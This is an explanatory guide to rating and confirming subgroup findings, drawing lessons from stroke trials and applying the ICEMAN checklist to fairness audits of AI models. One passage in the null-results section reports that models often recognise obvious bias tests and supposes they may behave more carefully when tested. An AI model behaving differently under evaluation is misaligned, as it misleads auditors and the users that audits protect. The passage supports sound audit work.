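An auditor who has found a gap, tested it and thought of a good explanation may still be wrong. Medical researchers have learned how often this happens by running second trials to check promising subgroup findings.

### Second trials in stroke

*The hazards of chasing subgroups in neutral stroke trials* (Bath, Howard and Hacke, 2025) describes five treatments for acute stroke. For each, a first trial showed no significant benefit overall but an apparent benefit in one subgroup, and researchers then ran a second trial in patients of that kind. Four of the second trials found no significant benefit. The fifth, of the drug piracetam, stopped early because success looked unlikely, and nobody published its results.

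One of the five treatments was nerinetide, a drug meant to protect brain cells. In the first trial, of 1,105 patients, it seemed to help the 446 who had not received a clot-dissolving drug. Of these, 59.3% regained their independence with nerinetide and 49.8% with placebo. *Efficacy and safety of nerinetide in acute ischaemic stroke* (Hill, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports the second trial, which enrolled 850 such patients. In that trial, 45% regained their independence with nerinetide and 46% with placebo. *Brain cytoprotection in acute ischemic stroke in the reperfusion era* describes a later analysis of three nerinetide trials, which found an apparent benefit in another subgroup, patients who were treated very early and then had their blood flow restored. The researchers chose that subgroup after the trials, so the benefit needs to be tested in a new trial.

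The evidence for glyceryl trinitrate, which lowers blood pressure, was stronger. Its first trial enrolled 4,011 patients, and among the 271 treated within six hours, the odds of a poor outcome were about half as high with the drug (odds ratio 0.51, 95% interval 0.32 to 0.80). The researchers had planned to examine time to treatment, and animal experiments also favoured early treatment. But in the second trial, which treated 1,149 patients in ambulances, the odds of a poor outcome were 25% higher with the drug (interval from 3% lower to 60% higher). The first trial had tested 15 subgroups, so at least one false finding was more likely than not.

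A second trial that fails to confirm a finding can also be inconclusive. In a first trial, surgery for bleeding in the brain seemed to help 517 patients whose bleeding was near the surface (odds ratio 0.69, p = 0.051). If the true effect equals an estimate with a p value of 0.05, a new trial of the same size has only a 50% chance of a significant result. Raising that chance to 80% takes about twice as many patients. The second trial had 601 patients, and its odds ratio of 0.86 (interval 0.62 to 1.20) is compatible with both the original estimate and no effect.

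Bath and colleagues chose these five pairs as illustrations, so the pairs do not give a failure rate. Still, the three researchers knew of no stroke subgroup finding from a single neutral trial that a second trial had confirmed. They do mention a success that began with pooled data. Three trials of the clot-dissolving drug alteplase together suggested a benefit when it was given between 3 and 4.5 hours after a stroke, and a new trial confirmed it.

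### Claims tested on outside data

Selby and colleagues covered more of medicine, examining 65 reports that analysed 162 trials to predict which patients benefit from a treatment. They judged 20 of 23 claims from risk models credible (87%), but only 10 of 31 claims from effect models (32%). Effect models search many traits for differences in a treatment's effect, as a causal forest does. The claims came from 31 risk models and 41 effect models, and the counts leave out analyses that claimed no difference.

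Researchers had tested only 10 of the 41 effect models on outside data, such as another trial or patients at other sites. Selby and colleagues judged the claims from 9 of those 10 models credible, compared with 1 of the 21 claims that had no such test. Part of this difference comes from their scoring, which usually raised a claim to moderate credibility if the model did well on outside data. Researchers whose models failed the test may also have been less likely to publish.

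There is reason to doubt subgroup searches done without outside data. Two teams ran causal forests on data from the same blood-pressure trials, and only one found that the treatment's effect varied among patients. In another report, some algorithms produced different results when the researchers changed only the random seed, the number that starts a program's random choices.

### The ICEMAN checklist, restated for audits

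*Instrument for the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses (ICEMAN)*, by Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues (2020), offers five questions for judging a claimed subgroup effect in a randomised trial. Before answering them, the assessor names one outcome, one scale and one trait that the treatment could not have changed.

1. Did the researchers correctly predict the direction of the difference? For an audit, a dated plan should name the group and say that it will gain less from the new model. "The effect may vary by age" counts for little, because people can explain either result afterwards. Bath and colleagues give the example of an operation on the neck arteries that seemed to help men more than women, perhaps because women's smaller arteries made it riskier. Had women done better, doctors could have blamed men's more advanced disease.

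2. Does earlier evidence support the difference? The best support for an audit is another randomised comparison in which the same group gained less from a similar change of model. A test with simulated profiles is indirect support. Evidence in the opposite direction lowers credibility most.

3. Does an interaction test make chance an unlikely explanation? ICEMAN treats a p value above 0.05 as very likely chance, 0.01 to 0.05 as likely chance or unclear, 0.005 to 0.01 as modest evidence against chance, and 0.005 or less as strong evidence. An auditor can use the same thresholds if the test allows for repeated answers from the same person.

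4. Did the researchers test only a few traits, or correct for the number? Three or fewer is best, and more than ten without a correction is worst. An auditor should also count the outcomes, exclusion rules and prompts they tried. In one trial of surgery on the neck arteries, researchers tested more than 20 traits and concluded that the operation was riskier for patients on low-dose aspirin. A later trial that assigned the dose at random suggested the opposite.

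5. If the trait is a matter of degree, did the researchers avoid arbitrary cut-offs? This applies to age, years of schooling and fluency. The best analysis uses the full range of values, and the worst picks the cut-off that gives the widest gap.

The user then rates the claim's credibility in one of four bands, which correspond roughly to a chance of less than 25%, 25% to 50%, 50% to 75% or more than 75% that the difference is real. One answer in the worst category or two milder weaknesses usually limit the rating to moderate, and two answers in the worst category usually limit it to low. Optional considerations, such as an effect that changes steadily with age or appears in related outcomes, can raise the rating.

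A very small p value does not make a finding credible if it does poorly on the other criteria. *The heterogeneous treatment effect of adjuvant therapy with corticosteroids* cites a surgical trial in which the benefit varied with patients' month of birth (p < 0.001). ICEMAN is also a demanding standard. *Differential Treatment Effects of Subgroup Analyses in Phase 3 Oncology Trials* applied it to claims from 379 cancer trials and rated the credibility of most of them low or very low.

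ICEMAN assumes random assignment, so it suits findings of an interaction between group and model. For a service gap, the auditor should also ask whether the result could be explained by groups making different kinds of requests or by some users having left. For a cue effect, the auditor should ask whether the gap appears across many profiles and several kinds of cue.

### Rating one finding

Suppose a developer randomly assigns 8,000 users to the finished model or to the checkpoint from just before preference training. Preference training raises ratings (out of 100) by 5.0 points among users under 60, but by 0.8 points among the 1,600 who are 60 or over. The difference between these effects (the interaction) is 4.2 points, with a standard error of 1.4 and a p value of 0.003. The auditor had planned to test eight traits, including age, and to correct for eight tests, but had not predicted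 which age group would gain more or chosen a cut-off. The auditor tried cut-offs of 50, 55, 60 and 65, and kept 60 because it gave the widest gap.

| Question | What the auditor has | Answer | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction predicted? | The plan named age but no direction | Probably no | Lower |
| Earlier evidence? | Model rankings differed by age in a large panel, which doesn't show who gains less from preference training | Little support | Lower |
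| Chance unlikely? | p = 0.003 | Yes | Higher |
| Few tests, or a correction? | p is below the corrected threshold of 0.006 | Definitely yes | Higher |
| Arbitrary cut-offs avoided? | The auditor chose the cut-off with the widest gap | Definitely no | Much lower |

The last answer alone means the finding can have at most moderate credibility. Given two further weaknesses, a fair rating is low credibility, meaning a 25% to 50% chance that the difference is real. If the auditor analysed age as a continuous trait and the interaction stayed as strong, the rating could rise to moderate.

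In medicine, when a subgroup finding gets a low credibility rating, doctors should rely on the treatment's overall effect and note the uncertainty. The average is a less reliable guide when users want opposite things. Even so, a low-rated finding about older users is too weak to publish as fact, and the sensible next step is to test it again.

### Confirming it on new users

The auditor first freezes the group's definition, the outcome, the models and the test, before anyone sees the new data. Definitions can easily change between trials, as they did for two of the stroke treatments. The first piracetam trial was planned to compare treatment before and after six hours, but the second relied on an apparent benefit within seven. The clomethiazole researchers had planned to divide patients by a severity score, but chose patients for the second trial by a pattern of symptoms instead. For a group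 found by a causal forest, the frozen definition should include the trained forest and the cut-off on its predictions.

The confirmation sample should be large enough to detect a gap smaller than 4.2 points, because significant estimates tend to be too large and this one was also the widest of four. Half the size, 2.1 points, is a reasonable guess. Assuming a standard deviation of 25 points and a sample in which half the users are aged 60 or over, a one-sided test in the direction already seen needs about 14,000 users for 80% power. If each person rates answers from both models and the two ratings have a correlation of 0.5, about 3,500 users are enough, but this requires a panel instead of the live product.

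Suppose the auditor recruits that panel, and ratings rise by 4.7 points among younger people and 2.4 among older ones. The gap is 2.3 points, with a standard error of 0.8 and a 95% interval from 0.6 to 4.0. The auditor should report the gap as 2.3 points, because averaging it with the original 4.2 would bring back the exaggeration that the new sample was meant to remove.

If the chance that the finding was real was 35% beforehand, a significant result raises it to

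(0.35 × 0.80) / (0.35 × 0.80 + 0.65 × 0.05) ≈ 90%

and a non-significant one would have lowered it to about 10%. This calculation assumes that a real gap would be 2.1 points. If it were smaller, the study would be more likely to miss it, and a non-significant result would be weaker evidence against it.

### Repeating it with other prompts, cues and models

A confirmation sample from the same study protects against chance patterns among users, but it repeats any quirks of the study's materials. Using a single prompt template is as risky as using a single profile, because collecting more answers cannot average out the template's quirks. An auditor with many stored answers can measure this problem as *BiAxisBias* (2026) does, by comparing two sets of 200 answers, one from a single template and one spread over 18 conditions, with the results from all 360 templates.

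A finding from one domain may not hold in another. In an earlier study of charitable aid, models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking applicants side by side. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five newer models to test whether this reversal also appeared in hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. When they reran the original charity materials on the same models, both differences were in the published direction, although either could have been due to chance. The reversal may therefore depend on something in those materials.

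Repeating a test can introduce new errors. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions, Black applicants seemed to lose 0.32 points on a five-point scale. But that part of the study used different applications for the two racial groups, and when the researchers compared the same applications, the effect of the wording was about 0.01 points. An auditor should check that every repeat still gives both groups the same requests.

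When a finding concerns the effect of a cue, the auditor should also vary the cue, because Weeber and colleagues found that this can change the result. Nor should the auditor generalize from one model to all language models. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) tested ten models with the same English prompts about a high-stakes moral choice and found that their biases differed, sometimes running in opposite directions.

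### How long a finding lasts

Even a confirmed finding can become out of date when the provider changes the model. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked models from five providers whether to invest in a start-up, and how much, varying only the founder's name and university. The study ran in September 2025 and again in September and October 2026, with 248,400 requests in total. A year after the first run, two of the four models audited in 2025 had been retired and a third was no longer available through the same service. The fourth still had the same name, but its pattern of bias had changed significantly.

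Every model favoured founders from elite universities each time Facchini tested it, but the size of the advantage changed. In the model that kept its name, the advantage shrank to about four fifths of its original size. The replacements for the other models also favoured these founders, but by different amounts, and one did so in whether it invested rather than in how much it offered. So if over-60s gain less from one model, they may also gain less from its successor, but the auditor can't assume that the gap is still 2.3 points.

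Providers promised between zero and six months' notice of changes, but they missed the deadline in both cases that Facchini could check. New York City accepts a bias audit of hiring software as evidence for up to a year. Facchini recommends a new audit whenever the model changes, and a label on every response showing which version produced it.

Auditors can keep a fixed set of requests from the affected group, rerun it regularly, and study real users again when the scores change, since they can't repeat a study of 3,500 people after every update. With an open model, they can also keep a copy of the model so that others can check the original finding later.

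### Reporting an audit that finds nothing

When an audit finds no significant gap, the auditor should report the largest gap that the data still allow. With 95% confidence, this is

measured gap + 1.645 × standard error

Suppose an auditor compares a group with 1,000 other users and measures a gap of 1 point, with the same standard deviation of 25. The auditor decided in advance to tolerate gaps of up to 5 points.

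| Users in the group | Standard error | Largest gap still allowed | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5.1 | 9.3 points | Unresolved |
| 100 | 2.6 | 5.3 points | Unresolved |
| 400 | 1.5 | 3.4 points | Any gap is within the tolerance |

The measured gap is not significant in any row, but only the last row supports the claim that the group is adequately served relative to others. An auditor who makes this claim about many groups at once needs the wider simultaneous bounds described earlier.

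In reporting their null result, Vohra and Ravikiran considered whether a ranking penalty as large as the one in the charity study, 0.067 places, could exist in other subjects. In hiring, the data allowed a penalty of at most 0.052 places, so they ruled out one of 0.067. They disclosed that they had reached this precision by collecting more rankings after seeing their first estimate. In lending and triage, the smallest penalties they could detect were 0.132 and 0.232 places, so they left the question open.

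They also planted false disparities in the triage data to test whether their analysis would detect them. It estimated a planted gap of 0.50 places at 0.48, but its estimate for a gap of 0.10 was compatible with zero. A chat auditor can run a similar test by secretly replacing one in ten of a group's successful answers with failed ones. If 80% of the answers were good, the measured success rate should fall by 8 points. If it barely changes, the judge or the labels are so inaccurate that a null result would be only weak evidence that there is no gap.

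A null result applies only to the conditions tested. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) found no such bias in short, tightly controlled cases. It limits this conclusion to the task tested and does not extend it to longer notes, dialect or free-text reasoning. It also recommends reporting how much a model's answers vary by chance.

Models can often detect that they are being tested. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models open-ended questions about what a request was for, the models' answers described obvious side-by-side comparisons as tests of fairness or bias 89% of the time, but disguised ones only 2% of the time. If a model behaves more carefully during an obvious test, a null result from that test may not hold in ordinary use.

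### Weighing the two mistakes

A false claim about a group can cause that group to be served badly. The first large trial of aspirin for people with brief, stroke-like attacks reported that aspirin prevented strokes in men but not in women. As Schandelmaier and colleagues recount, many doctors withheld aspirin from women for years, but later studies did not find the difference. A developer could make a similar mistake by simplifying answers for older users who had no problem with the original ones.

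Missing a real gap leaves the affected users with poor service that no one has a reason to fix. Bath and colleagues note that some researchers accept interactions with p values up to 0.10 to reduce this risk, because interaction tests have low power. Others want stricter thresholds because trials test so many subgroups.

The right threshold depends on what the auditor will do next. Let P be the chance that a finding is real, F the cost of acting on a false one and M the cost of ignoring a real one. Acting has the lower expected cost when

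P > F / (F + M)

If ignoring a real gap is nine times as bad as running an unnecessary confirmation study, the study is worthwhile whenever P exceeds 10%. For a public accusation, a false claim might be three times as bad as staying silent about a real gap, which raises the threshold to 75%. In the example, the original finding had about a 35% chance of being real, enough to justify a second study but not an accusation. The confirmed finding, at 90%, exceeds both thresholds. People will disagree about how bad each error is, and those in the affected group may put M much higher than the developer does, so auditors should state the values they assumed.

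### Acting on a finding and checking the repair

The confirmed finding is that preference training helped older users less than younger ones. It still raised older users' ratings by 2.4 points, so returning them to the earlier checkpoint would serve them worse. The developer has good reason to look for the cause, for example by reading older users' conversations and checking how many older people supplied preference data. If few did, collecting more comparisons from them is a sensible fix to try. The finding does not justify guessing each user's age and changing the answers to match, since the 2.4 points are an average and some older users may have gained as much as younger ones.

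A before-and-after comparison is a poor test of whether a repair worked. In the example, the measured gap fell from 4.2 points to 2.3 without any change to the model, because the first estimate was too high. A developer who had released a repair between the two studies could have credited it with closing nearly half of the gap.

The developer should name older users in advance as the group to test, then randomly assign new users to the current or the repaired model. Detecting a 2-point improvement among older users with 80% power requires 4,900 of them, or 1,225 if each rates both models. None of them should have supplied data for the repair. If the developer tries several repairs and keeps the best, the chosen repair needs a fresh test.

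The trial should also measure how the repair affects younger users. A repair that lowers their ratings by 2.3 points would close the gap without helping older users. To guard against this, the developer can require before the trial that older users' ratings rise and that the largest loss for younger users consistent with the data be no more than a small amount, such as 1 point.
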